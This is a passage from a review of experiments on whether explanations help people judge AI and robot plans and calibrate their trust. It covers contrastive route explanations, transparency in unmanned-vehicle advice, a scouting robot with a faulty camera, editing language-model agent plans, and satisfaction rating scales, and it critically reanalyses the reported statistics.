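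The researchers combined the two measures into a score from −4 to +4, which adds a person's confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. For misaligned plans, the model's estimated average was −0.24 without explanations and 1.48 with them. The slightly negative score means that confidence in wrong answers outweighed confidence in right ones.

Every explanation defended the robot's choice, so people who simply believed the explanations would have accepted every plan. To reject a misaligned plan, they had to disagree with the robot's claim that a saving was not worth its drawbacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use a planner's contrastive explanation to reject its plan.

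The study does not show which part of the explanation participants needed. A bare list of alternative routes with their times, collisions and intrusiveness might have worked just as well, but no group received one. The robot's stated reasons may have added nothing or even made the task harder. Participants also had exact prices and were allowed to use a calculator, so they could settle a question about priorities with arithmetic. Parents who feel that punctuality matters "quite a lot" would find the comparison harder.

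The method can leave out the route that the person would like best, because the program requires each alternative to improve in one respect but still weighs the remaining concerns by the planner's priorities. The figures for the alternatives also come from the planner's model of the building. If a corridor has collapsed and the model still shows it as open, the comparisons will be wrong as well. These explanations can therefore expose wrong priorities, but they cannot reveal factual errors in the model.

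### Plans that do not work

To spot an invalid plan, a person has to follow its steps and check that each is possible. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this with 30 people recruited online. In each task, a robot with two grippers had to move balls between rooms. An invalid plan might have the robot go from room 1 to room 2 when it was in room 3, or leave a ball in the wrong room at the end.

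Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners and received a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. One was a symbolic planner whose plans were always correct. The other three were versions of the language model GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for half of the GPT-4o plans to be correct, so that proportion is little evidence of how well language models plan today.

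People judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans correctly (76%) with the plain version of the language model and 1.76 (88%) with the version that came with explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations help people evaluate plans better.

But the explanation told participants whether the plan was right and, if not, named the mistake, for example that the robot had failed to move a certain ball. With the plain language model, participants decided before learning whether the plan was correct, but with explanations they decided afterwards. So the experiment tested whether people would use a correct verdict, not whether an explanation helped them reach one. Anyone who followed the verdict would have scored 2 out of 2, so the more surprising result is that people still got about one judgement in eight wrong.

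The published statistics are also inconsistent. The paper gives Z = −4.59 and p = 0.020 for this comparison, but a Z of −4.59 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000004. The averages help explain the discrepancy. Neither 1.76 nor 1.52 is possible for 30 people, but both are possible for 29, with 51 and 44 right answers out of 58.

Chen and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which should leave out people who score the same in both conditions. The printed Z matches the formula's result when all 29 people are counted as having changed. The averages fit a pattern in which eight people judged one more plan correctly with explanations, one judged one fewer, and twenty scored the same. This pattern gives Z = −2.33 and p = 0.020, so the printed p-value is probably right and the printed Z wrong. The reported effect size of 0.85, which comes from the Z, should be about 0.43.

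Participants in the study averaged 1.76 for accuracy with the symbolic planner and 1.52 with the plain language model. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign that people evaluate plans more accurately when the planner is more often correct, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). A person who accepts everything scores 2 with a planner that is always right and 1 with a planner that is right half the time. The difference could therefore come entirely from a tendency to accept plans, which is why accuracy needs to be split into hits and correct rejections.

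A fairer test would explain to people how the plan is meant to work, without saying whether it does, and see whether they find the faulty step. It would also need explanations that can be wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations in this study by hand, and all were accurate. A language model that makes a mistake in a plan may repeat it in its explanation, and a fluent defence of an impossible step could make the mistake harder to spot.

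### Recommendations for unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have studied similar decisions for longer, usually with an operator who directs several unmanned vehicles. Software recommends one plan and offers an alternative, and the recommendation is sometimes wrong. The researchers vary the software's transparency, which is how much the display shows of its reasoning, predicted results and uncertainty. They usually compare more information with less, so even participants shown the least information see the recommendation.

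Mercado and colleagues published an influential experiment of this kind in 2016. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, participants worked through 24 scenarios, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The software always ranked Plan A above Plan B, but messages to the participants supported Plan A in only 63% of scenarios, and Plan B was better in the rest.

At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. At the next, they also saw the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they could cover the area. The highest level added statements of uncertainty, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in ways the software could not predict. The table shows the results reported in Bhaskara's 2017 review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The figures for the lowest level are calculated from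 the improvements reported there.

| Information | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Sensitivity, calculated roughly from these averages, rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and then to 2.1. The reasons helped people both accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, while the statements of uncertainty helped them almost only to reject bad ones. Participants were right about 68%, 80% and 86% of the time at the three levels, compared with 63% for someone who accepted every recommendation. If the wrong recommendations were spread evenly, each participant saw only about three of them at each level.

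Showing uncertainty may have helped because it pointed people to the part of the reasoning most likely to be wrong. A follow-up experiment by Stowers and colleagues in 2016 separated uncertainty from the other information. Barnes and colleagues report that showing uncertainty again improved decisions, most clearly by helping people reject wrong recommendations. But Bhaskara notes that the published study lacks the statistics needed to judge whether the differences were significant.

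#### When more information did not help with rejection

Later experiments were less reassuring. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two vehicles in 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and adjust for conditions such as rain. The software recommended the right vehicle in 75% of missions. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores.

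The calculations let participants find the software's errors by comparing the map with the chart of scores. For example, if the software had overlooked a patch of rain on a vehicle's path, the rain appeared on the map but not in the chart.

People accepted 91% of right recommendations when they saw the calculations and 86% when they did not. But they rejected 73% of wrong recommendations with the calculations and 72% without them, which was not a significant difference. Either way, the average participant accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block of 100 missions. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 because people accepted more right recommendations, and bias moved further towards acceptance, from −0.25 to −0.39. The title's claim that transparency improves accuracy is correct, but the improvement did not come from rejecting more wrong recommendations.

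*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of task and a similar result. More transparency raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% but had no significant overall effect on correct rejections. But Bhaskara and colleagues reported in 2021 that greater transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity.

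A likely reason is that people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking, perhaps because a detailed display looks like evidence that someone has already checked. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants check the software's advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. People with more transparent software checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. In the 2024 experiment, too, people reached correct decisions about a second faster when they could see the calculations.

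Loft and colleagues varied how much money depended on each decision. When more was at risk, participants were more likely to verify the advice and to reject it if it was wrong. This suggests that some false alarms occur because people who could find the error choose not to make the effort.

Extra information can also undo the benefit of a good explanation. In an experiment that Bhaskara's review describes, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while software suggested route changes. When the software gave a short reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when it gave no reason. When it also showed how long ago the report of fog had arrived, the improvement disappeared. Participants may not have known what to conclude from a report that was an hour old.

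#### Stating confidence

Software can also display its confidence in a recommendation. In the 2024 experiment, half of the participants saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had told them meant 90% or 60%. The labels were accurate, so participants had good reason to check the less confident recommendations more carefully.

The confidence labels changed how willing participants were to accept a recommendation but did not make them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants rejected 74% of wrong recommendations labeled somewhat confident and 64% of those labeled highly confident. They also accepted fewer right recommendations with the lower confidence label, 87% compared with 91%. Sensitivity, which measures this ability to tell right from wrong recommendations, was about the same for both labels, at 1.87 and 1.80. People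 who saw no labels did equally well overall.

The lower rejection rate for confident recommendations matters because planning researchers hope to build software that deserves confidence. *Transparent Automated Advice* also found that, among people with the most transparent display, those with more reliable software rejected a smaller share of its wrong advice. In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the plans were bad. If a planner erred only once in a thousand plans, people would have far less reason to look for errors and might miss a larger share of them than these experiments suggest.

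### Improving a costly plan

People who recognise a poor plan may then have to improve it, which is harder than rejecting it. *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) asked 247 people to send delivery trucks to the regions where they would earn the most. Four programs each proposed a set of routes, and these earned 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the maximum revenue. Participants could accept the routes or change them.

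People trusted the worst bot less than the best one, but their final routes were still worse with each of the three flawed bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people stayed too close to the bots' proposals, a tendency known as anchoring. This is plausible, but someone who plans well alone and keeps a bot's routes only when they are better would also do best with the perfect bot, because it gives them the right answer. To show anchoring, the researchers would have needed a group that planned without any bot.

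Before they started, participants in the study also received either no explanation of how the bots worked or one in the form of text, a flowchart or worked examples. These explanations covered the general method, not the particular routes, so they could not have shown that a particular assignment was faulty. The researchers report which explanation people preferred (written text was the most common first choice, at 40%), but not whether any of them led to better routes.

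Participants who said they were familiar with route planning tended to trust the bots more and produce worse routes, with correlations of 0.23 and −0.23. For familiarity with algorithms, the correlations were 0.25 and −0.34. Participants reported their own familiarity, and some may have overstated it, so the result does not show that professional dispatchers would do badly. It does suggest that researchers should test a planner's intended users directly rather than assume that people familiar with such tools will catch the planner's mistakes.

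## Trust and its calibration

People can judge individual plans well and still have the wrong opinion of the planner that made them. Researchers study this opinion through self-reported trust and reliance. Self-reported trust is what people state on a questionnaire, for example by rating how far they agree that a robot is competent. Reliance, which some papers call compliance, is what people do with advice, usually measured as the share of recommendations they follow. The two don't always match. A parent may say she trusts the route planner but check every route on a map, or she may distrust it and follow it anyway because she has no time to think of something better.

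Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in or reliance on a planner and how often the planner is right. It can refer to the system as a whole or to single recommendations. Suppose a family has two route planners, one that picks a good route on 95 days out of 100 and one that does so on 80. The mother trusts the better planner more, so her trust is calibrated to the system as a whole, but she can't tell whether its route is good on a given morning. The father thinks the planners are equally good, but he ignores them on days when the traffic data are old because he has noticed that bad routes come on those days. His reliance is calibrated to single recommendations. The mother would make the better choice if the family could keep only one planner, but the father would be late less often.

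Experiments that report how often people accept good plans and reject bad ones measure calibration to individual recommendations. A trust questionnaire given only once, after many recommendations, cannot measure this.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that most studies ask people to rate their trust in a system and treat a higher rating as a success, although the researchers usually have no way of knowing whether people should trust it. A rise from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale may be warranted if the planner is nearly always right, but not if it is wrong half the time. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the growth in trust reported by players in Chakraborti and colleagues' search-and-rescue study.

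To find out whether explanations calibrate trust to a system, an experiment needs planners that deserve different amounts of it.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied both the robot's explanations and its reliability. In their online game, each player completed three missions, searching a town of eight buildings with a simulated robot in each. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The player then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart its search of the town. Players saw what was inside each building when they entered, so they could learn from the robot's mistakes.

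The robot had a sensor for chemical and other weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone for overhearing conversations. It combined their readings into a probability of danger and made the recommendation with the best expected result, weighing the player's health against the time lost. The reliable version was always right. The faulty version's camera missed gunmen, so it declared some dangerous buildings safe, and about one in six of its recommendations was wrong.

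Some players received only the robot's recommendation. Others also received a confidence explanation, which stated how confident the robot was (78%, for example), or an observation explanation, which listed what each sensor had detected. Both types of explanation could expose an error. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, an observation explanation showed the conflict directly, and a confidence explanation showed a lower percentage.

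Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people and analysed the 140 who completed the study. Each person worked with one version of the robot.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust, out of 7 | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
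| Reliable | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable | Observations | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Reliable | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |

With the faulty robot, confidence explanations raised correct decisions from 71.9% to 91.9% and trust from 4.31 to 6.15. Observation explanations had similar effects, and all these differences were statistically significant. With the reliable robot, neither kind of explanation significantly changed any measure.

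Without explanations, people trusted a robot that never made a mistake 2.08 points more than one with a broken camera. With confidence explanations, the gap was only 0.03, so the explanations made people's trust less well calibrated to the reliability of the whole system.

Calibration to single recommendations improved, however. The paper's averages allow an estimate of how often people followed the faulty robot when it was right and when it was wrong. Let a be the share of right recommendations that people followed and b the share of wrong ones. Since five sixths of the recommendations were right:

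share followed = (5/6) × a + (1/6) × b

share of correct decisions = (5/6) × a + (1/6) × (1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1/6) × (2b − 1). Without explanations, this difference was 74.2% − 71.9% = 2.3%, so b was about 57% and a about 78%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these estimates:

| Explanation from the faulty robot | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
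|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Observations | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

The estimates are rough because teams that had to start again encountered some buildings more than once. They still show why the overall rate of following recommendations is a poor measure of calibration. With confidence explanations, that rate rose by about ten percentage points, which was not a significant change, but people became much more likely to follow correct recommendations and half as likely to follow wrong ones.

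The loss of calibration to the whole system is harder to assess, because each participant rated only one of the two robots and a seven-point scale has no correct rating for a robot that is right five times out of six. But the robots differed in reliability, and the ratings no longer reflected that difference when the robots gave confidence explanations.

### Why people trusted the faulty robot

Wang and colleagues concede that the higher trust in the faulty robot "may seem problematic", but reply that people may have trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people were told beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes. That kind of explanation excuses mistakes without helping people identify which recommendations are wrong, yet it also raised trust in an unreliable aid.

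The results partly support this reply. People working with the faulty robot and its confidence explanations made correct decisions about as often as people working with the reliable robot. If trust means expecting to do well with the robot's help, similar ratings are reasonable. But the questionnaire was about the robot's ability, and its camera was still faulty when it explained its recommendations. A commander who used these ratings to choose a robot to send out alone could easily pick the faulty one.

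*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes the same game and provides further support. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the planner cannot observe everything that matters.) One explanation reported the weapon sensor and the camera but left out the microphone. Players could work out from it that the camera was unreliable, but when the camera detected nobody, they still did not know whether to put on the gear. With this explanation, trust in the faulty robot was 4.28 and 74.0% of decisions were correct, about the same as with no explanation, so giving an explanation was not enough by itself to raise trust.

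The same paper reveals two weaknesses in the main comparison. First, the researchers recruited the groups with no explanation in one round and the groups with confidence and full observation explanations in a later one. The averages in the two papers match, so the 140-person comparison seems to use the same data and to compare people recruited at different times. Second, people dropped out only from the groups that received explanations. The published group sizes suggest that about 19 of the 100 people assigned to confidence or full observation explanations are missing from the results.

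Participants who dropped out may have been less patient or careful than those who stayed. But even if a quarter of the people assigned to the faulty robot with confidence explanations had dropped out, and would have done no better than people without explanations, the group would still have averaged about 87% correct decisions. The dropouts are therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

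*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. By the last mission, trust correlated more strongly with the share of a person's own decisions that were correct (0.54) than with the share of recommendations they followed (0.28). Trust was highest among people who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right. This fits the idea that trust depends on knowing when to follow the robot. However, the analysis combined people who had received different explanations, so useful explanations could have produced the same correlation by separately raising trust and improving decisions.

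#### Better decisions with less understanding

In the 140-person experiment, confidence explanations also raised people's ratings of how well they understood the faulty robot's decision-making, from 3.66 to 5.51 out of 7. Wang and colleagues found this concerning, because people cannot tell from a percentage how the robot reached its conclusion. They acknowledge that they measured understanding only by self-report, so they cannot say whether people understood.

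For their 2018 follow-up, *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military school, who each completed eight missions. Every student worked both with and without confidence explanations, in varying order, which avoids the problem of groups recruited at different times. The robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings in each town. After each mission, students took a test in which they had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair.

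| Outcome | No explanation | Confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Rated understanding, out of 7 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score on the repair question, out of 1 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Trust rose by two points while reliance fell by ten percentage points, so a study that measured trust by reliance would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that used a questionnaire.

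Wang and colleagues found that students followed 78.9% of the recommendations from a robot that was right 80% of the time, and they take this as a sign of calibration. The match is weak evidence, because a person who followed 80% of the recommendations at random would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is worse than following all of them. The students' accuracy is better evidence, because those with explanations made 85.1% of their decisions correctly, more than they could have achieved by always following the robot.

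Most surprisingly, students who received explanations felt that they understood the robot better but were worse at saying what was wrong with it when asked the repair question. Wang and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the stated confidence and stopped thinking about where the recommendations came from, whereas students without explanations had to work out the robot's faults from experience.

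In this experiment, people's reliance on the robot became better calibrated even though they understood less about its fault. This differs from the usual argument for explaining plans, which is that people's trust becomes calibrated because they understand the planner better. This calibration depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. If the microphone had failed as well as the camera, the robot might have reported high confidence when it was wrong, and people who had learned only to watch the percentage would have had little chance of noticing.

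The follow-up also shows that factors unrelated to reliability can affect trust ratings. In the first mission, students gave a robot that looked like a dog an average trust rating of 3.58, compared with 4.39 for one on wheels, although the two worked identically. The difference disappeared from the second mission onwards, once students had seen how the robots behaved.

### Editing and supervising a language model's plans

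People might calibrate their trust by working on a plan themselves instead of reading an explanation of it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. A language-model agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and organising a trip to Japan. It then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. The researchers expected editing a plan to encourage the critical attitude that programmers bring to debugging.

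The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long outdated, so its error rate does not indicate what current agents can do. The experiment is still informative about how people respond to a tidy but flawed plan.

Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people. One group accepted the agent's plan and actions as they were. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could not edit the plan but could approve, correct or replace each action during execution. The fourth could edit the plan and intervene during execution.

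After the planning stage, everyone answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5 and counted trust as calibrated in two cases:

- the person trusted a plan rated 5
- the person distrusted a plan rated below 5

Average calibrated trust in the plans was 50% or 51% in every group, so neither editing nor supervision improved it. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score exactly 50%. The results for individual tasks suggest that people came close to doing this. In the two groups that could not edit, they trusted about 87% of the plans, whether flawless or flawed.

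One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. In the groups that could not edit plans, more than four in five people trusted this plan, and none of them got the right result. The tutorial had explained the rule, but a reader who forgot it would see nothing wrong with the plan. Even among people who could split the step, only 10% to 13% got a correct result.

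The scoring makes people's judgement look somewhat worse than it was. Participants answered a question about the outcome, but the researchers scored the answer by the quality of the plan. The credit card plan was rated only 3, but it led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent carried it out automatically, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was flawless, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out and succeeded only 6% of the time without human involvement. Participants who distrusted that plan were counted as miscalibrated even though they were right about the outcome.

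Involvement had mixed effects on the results. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, from a rating of 2.0 to about 2.3, but made all three flawless plans worse. Supervising the execution raised the success rate for the trip from 6% to 23%, because some people noticed the unsuitable itinerary. Across all six tasks, 47% to 56% of outcomes were correct in each group, and involvement had no consistent advantage.

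People who edited plans were also less confident in them and found the work more demanding. Their lower confidence did not help them tell good plans from bad ones. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct (correlation −0.20).

He et al. think the plans misled people by being plausible. The plans were clearly organised and covered most of what each task required, and one participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This explanation is likely but untested, because no participant saw the same faults in a badly written plan. People may also tend to say yes when asked whether they trust a plan. He et al. also report that trust was much better calibrated when the plan was good. This correlation is not evidence of good judgement, because someone who trusts every plan will appear well calibrated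 whenever the plan is good.

### Explanations or correct results

Researchers disagree about what produces trust, and some think explanations build it. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues developed a program that explains an automated car's decisions by simulating what would have happened under other circumstances, and found that its explanations increased people's trust in autonomous vehicles. *Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports two large online studies in which explanations of the risk and the car's next manoeuvre reduced discomfort and helped people understand what the car was doing.

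A larger study gives this view less support. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) had 800 people experience simulated automated driving. Explanations from a stochastic, or probabilistic, planner appeared during the drive. According to Goldman's summary in Baier, Keane and colleagues' seminar report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the explanations gave three types of information (the next action, a contrast with an alternative, and value) on three timing schedules. The comparison group saw only a moving display of a kind familiar to drivers.

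People who received explanations reported significantly less misunderstanding. Their trust rose significantly only in narrower groups, such as people over 60 who had used driver-assistance features before and did not already distrust them. Researchers can divide a sample in many ways by age, gender, experience and prior attitude, and if they test 20 subgroups at the usual threshold, they should expect about one significant result by chance. The finding for older drivers therefore needs a new study designed to test it. It also matters whether the car deserved more trust than these drivers already had in it.

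The opposing view is that trust depends mainly on whether plans are correct. Chen and colleagues interpret their results for language-model planners this way, because correctness affected trust and explanations made no significant difference. Correctness also had a strong effect with the scouting robots. Without explanations, trust was 2.08 points higher for the reliable robot than for the faulty one.

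But confidence explanations raised trust in the faulty robot by nearly as much, 1.84 points, without making it more reliable. They had no effect on trust in the reliable robot, perhaps because its ratings were already near the top of the scale. Correctness therefore cannot explain all of the trust in that experiment, unless it includes the correctness of the player's own decisions.

Correctness can affect trust only if people find out about it. Players in the scouting game learned the truth when they entered each building. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had to judge each plan before they saw what it led to, and their trust had almost no correlation with the plan's quality (0.06). After they saw the agent carry out the plan, the correlation was 0.26.

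Most of these results make sense if people judge a planner by how well things go when they use it. A reliable planner earns trust by giving good advice, and a faulty one can earn it if its explanations help people avoid its mistakes. That would explain why the scouting robot's two-sensor explanation, which did not help people decide, left trust unchanged. It might also explain why explanations had only a limited effect on trust in Goldman and colleagues' study, since a passenger who is only watching an automated drive can do little with them.

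*What did my car say?* (2025) reports a simulated driving study of 232 people in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The car drove identically whether its explanation was right or wrong, but people who received wrong explanations rated its driving ability lower and felt less comfortable relying on it. The lower ratings could be poor calibration, since the driving was the same. They could also be a sensible precaution, because a car that gives the wrong reason for braking may have misread the road, even if it braked at the right moment.

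## Satisfaction ratings and proxy tasks as stand-ins for understanding

Asking participants to rate an explanation is much easier than writing test questions with right answers. Gyevnar and Towers observe that when researchers in explainable reinforcement learning involve people at all, they commonly rely on such ratings. Several studies of plan explanations do the same.

The ratings cover three related opinions: how adequate a person finds an explanation (satisfaction), how well they think they understand the plan or the planner (felt understanding), and which explanation they would choose over another (preference). A parent might be satisfied with a two-line note about the route, believe she understands the planner, and still prefer a map. Even then, she might be unable to predict which road the planner will choose tomorrow.

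### What a satisfaction score measures

Researchers often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they sufficiently understand" the system, so the scale partly measures felt understanding. People rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. The statements are that the explanation:

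- lets them know how the system works
- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the system is

Some researchers use a version with eight statements, as in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

Suppose the planner sends the parents by the long road and adds, "The planner compared the distances, the opening hours and your goals, and this route came out best." This explanation is true, clear and seemingly thorough, so a parent could reasonably rate it as satisfying, detailed enough and complete. But it leaves out the closed bridge, so she will still try the short road the next time she drives without the planner. She cannot mark the explanation down for this omission because she does not know about the closure.

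In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people rate such empty explanations as highly as informative ones. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing a state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants worked through ten practice scenarios and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 received no explanations, another empty ones, and the third informative ones. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that this "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative one was that the person would live a long time and should therefore wait for larger payments.

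Everyone then worked through ten new scenarios without explanations. People who had received informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between the informative and empty groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0025). But those two groups were about equally satisfied with the software that had explained the answers. An equivalence test supported a gap of less than half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

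The wording of the questions may matter, since one of the satisfaction statements, "I enjoyed the AI agent", has little to do with learning. Other statements asked whether the explanations had given helpful insight for later scenarios, and the ratings on these were inconclusive, neither significantly different nor demonstrably similar. People who made smaller errors also tended to give higher ratings for insight (correlation −0.32 between rating and error). Participants saw their error and their bonus after every test decision and filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so they may have rated the explanations by how well the test had gone rather than by a sense of what they had learned.

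The empty explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did. This goes against the researchers' prediction, and against the claim from their earlier chess study that most explanations raise satisfaction.

### Planning studies that rest on ratings

In 2021, Krarup and colleagues used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to evaluate their software for answering contrastive questions. Twenty volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and researchers, imagined working in a warehouse and questioned a plan for its robots. Ten people saw the original plan beside the alternative that answered their question, with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw both plans without the colouring and highlighting.

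The median rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without it. People with highlighting also asked more questions (5.1 on average, compared with 3.7) and spent about three minutes longer with the software. Both groups received an alternative plan, so the experiment tested the value of highlighting the differences. It cannot show whether contrastive explanations are better than none.

The reported p-value, about 0.0000001, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It matches a test on 160 separate ratings, which is what 20 people would produce by rating eight statements each. But one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If any two of a person's ratings have a correlation of 0.5, eight of them carry as much information as

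8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent ratings. The test statistic then falls from 5.57 to about 2.6, and with 20 people the p-value rises to about 0.02. The difference in satisfaction is therefore probably real but much less certain than it appears.

Krarup and colleagues describe the scale as a way to evaluate the understanding that participants gained. But nobody had to answer a question about the warehouse, so the ratings show only that people felt they understood more. The most useful results came from four open-ended questions, which only the group with highlighting received. One participant had "no problem understanding the plan thanks to the system". Others wanted to know the logic behind an action, or asked for a sentence or a picture of the robots instead of two lists of steps, needs that the median rating of 4 did not reveal.

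#### Seven explanations of a robot's route

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people recruited online three grid maps, each with the best route for a robot. Every participant rated seven versions of the explanation for each route:

- no explanation
- one move, such as going east at square 10
- one move, with the reason that it leads to the shortest route
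- one move, with the reason that it leaves the most flexibility later
- every move on the route
- only the critical moves, where a different choice would make the route worse
- the critical moves with both kinds of reason

People rated how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it to be correct. This is trust in the explanation, and someone could trust a sentence about a route without trusting the robot to drive it.

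Adding a reason to a single move raised rated understanding. The reason about the shortest route also raised trust, while the one about flexibility made little difference. Listing only the critical moves lowered both ratings. When participants chose between the two versions without reasons, 57.7% preferred the list of every move and 26.3% the list of critical moves. Yet a list of every move only restates the plan and doesn't explain why the robot chose it.

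The researchers predicted that the version with all three features would increase understanding, but they report that it did not, probably because it covered only the critical moves. They still write in their abstract that their contrastive explanations can improve understanding and trust. This is fair for the single moves with reasons, but not for the full version. People spent less time on the full version than on the list of every move. The researchers interpret this as a lower mental burden, but people may also have read the full version less carefully.

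The study shows which descriptions people found clear and believable. Its comparison with no explanation adds little, since nobody can claim to understand information they have not received. The study does not show whether the lower ratings for critical moves reflect worse understanding. In the paper's example, the full list has seven moves, while the critical list has four and a note that all other choices lead to equivalent routes. Only the shorter list shows where a wrong turn would matter. Asking participants to mark those squares on the map would have tested whether they had noticed. Every explanation was also correct, so the higher trust may have been deserved, but the study could not show whether people would have trusted a false explanation less.

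#### Explanations tailored by a language model

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a program that instructs a language model to explain plans with a level of detail, tone and format suited to the user. In one of its two examples, three robots and a human worker share the jobs on a building site, and the explanation has to cover the trade-off between cost and the chance of success.

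The 32 participants were 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and four people who worked in finance or management. Each read an explanation designed for their group and rated how appropriate its detail, tone and format were. They then chose what they wanted for each of the three, and the language model wrote a second version. For the building site, the second version scored higher in 40 of the 96 pairs of ratings, lower in 30 and the same in 26. For a similar example on a farm, it scored higher in 45 and lower in 23.

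These comparisons are hard to interpret because participants first rated how appropriate the tone was and then rated whether it was better. Someone who thought the first tone was perfect and the second equally good could answer 5 and then 3, which would count as a decline. This could explain why the finance and management group seemed to dislike the new tone in the building-site example. All four had given the first version the maximum score, so their ratings could not rise.

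Most participants also reported that the second version helped them understand the plan better. But they were reading about the same plan for the second time, and no group read two untailored versions, so repetition alone might explain this answer. Since participants had just specified what they wanted, the study mainly tested whether a language model could follow their instructions. Vázquez and colleagues present the results as exploratory and call for caution. A few factual questions, such as which robot lays the foundations or how likely the plan is to fail, would have shown whether people learned more from the version they had asked for.

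COMPASS is designed to adjust its explanations according to whether users accept them, so the choice of measure matters more here than in an ordinary evaluation. In a worked scenario, a rise in rejections from 8 to 57 leads it to replace paragraphs with step-by-step lists for AI experts. If users are as happy with empty explanations as with informative ones, as they were in the pension experiment, their acceptances will not lead such a program to favour the informative ones.

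### When people rate the less useful explanation higher

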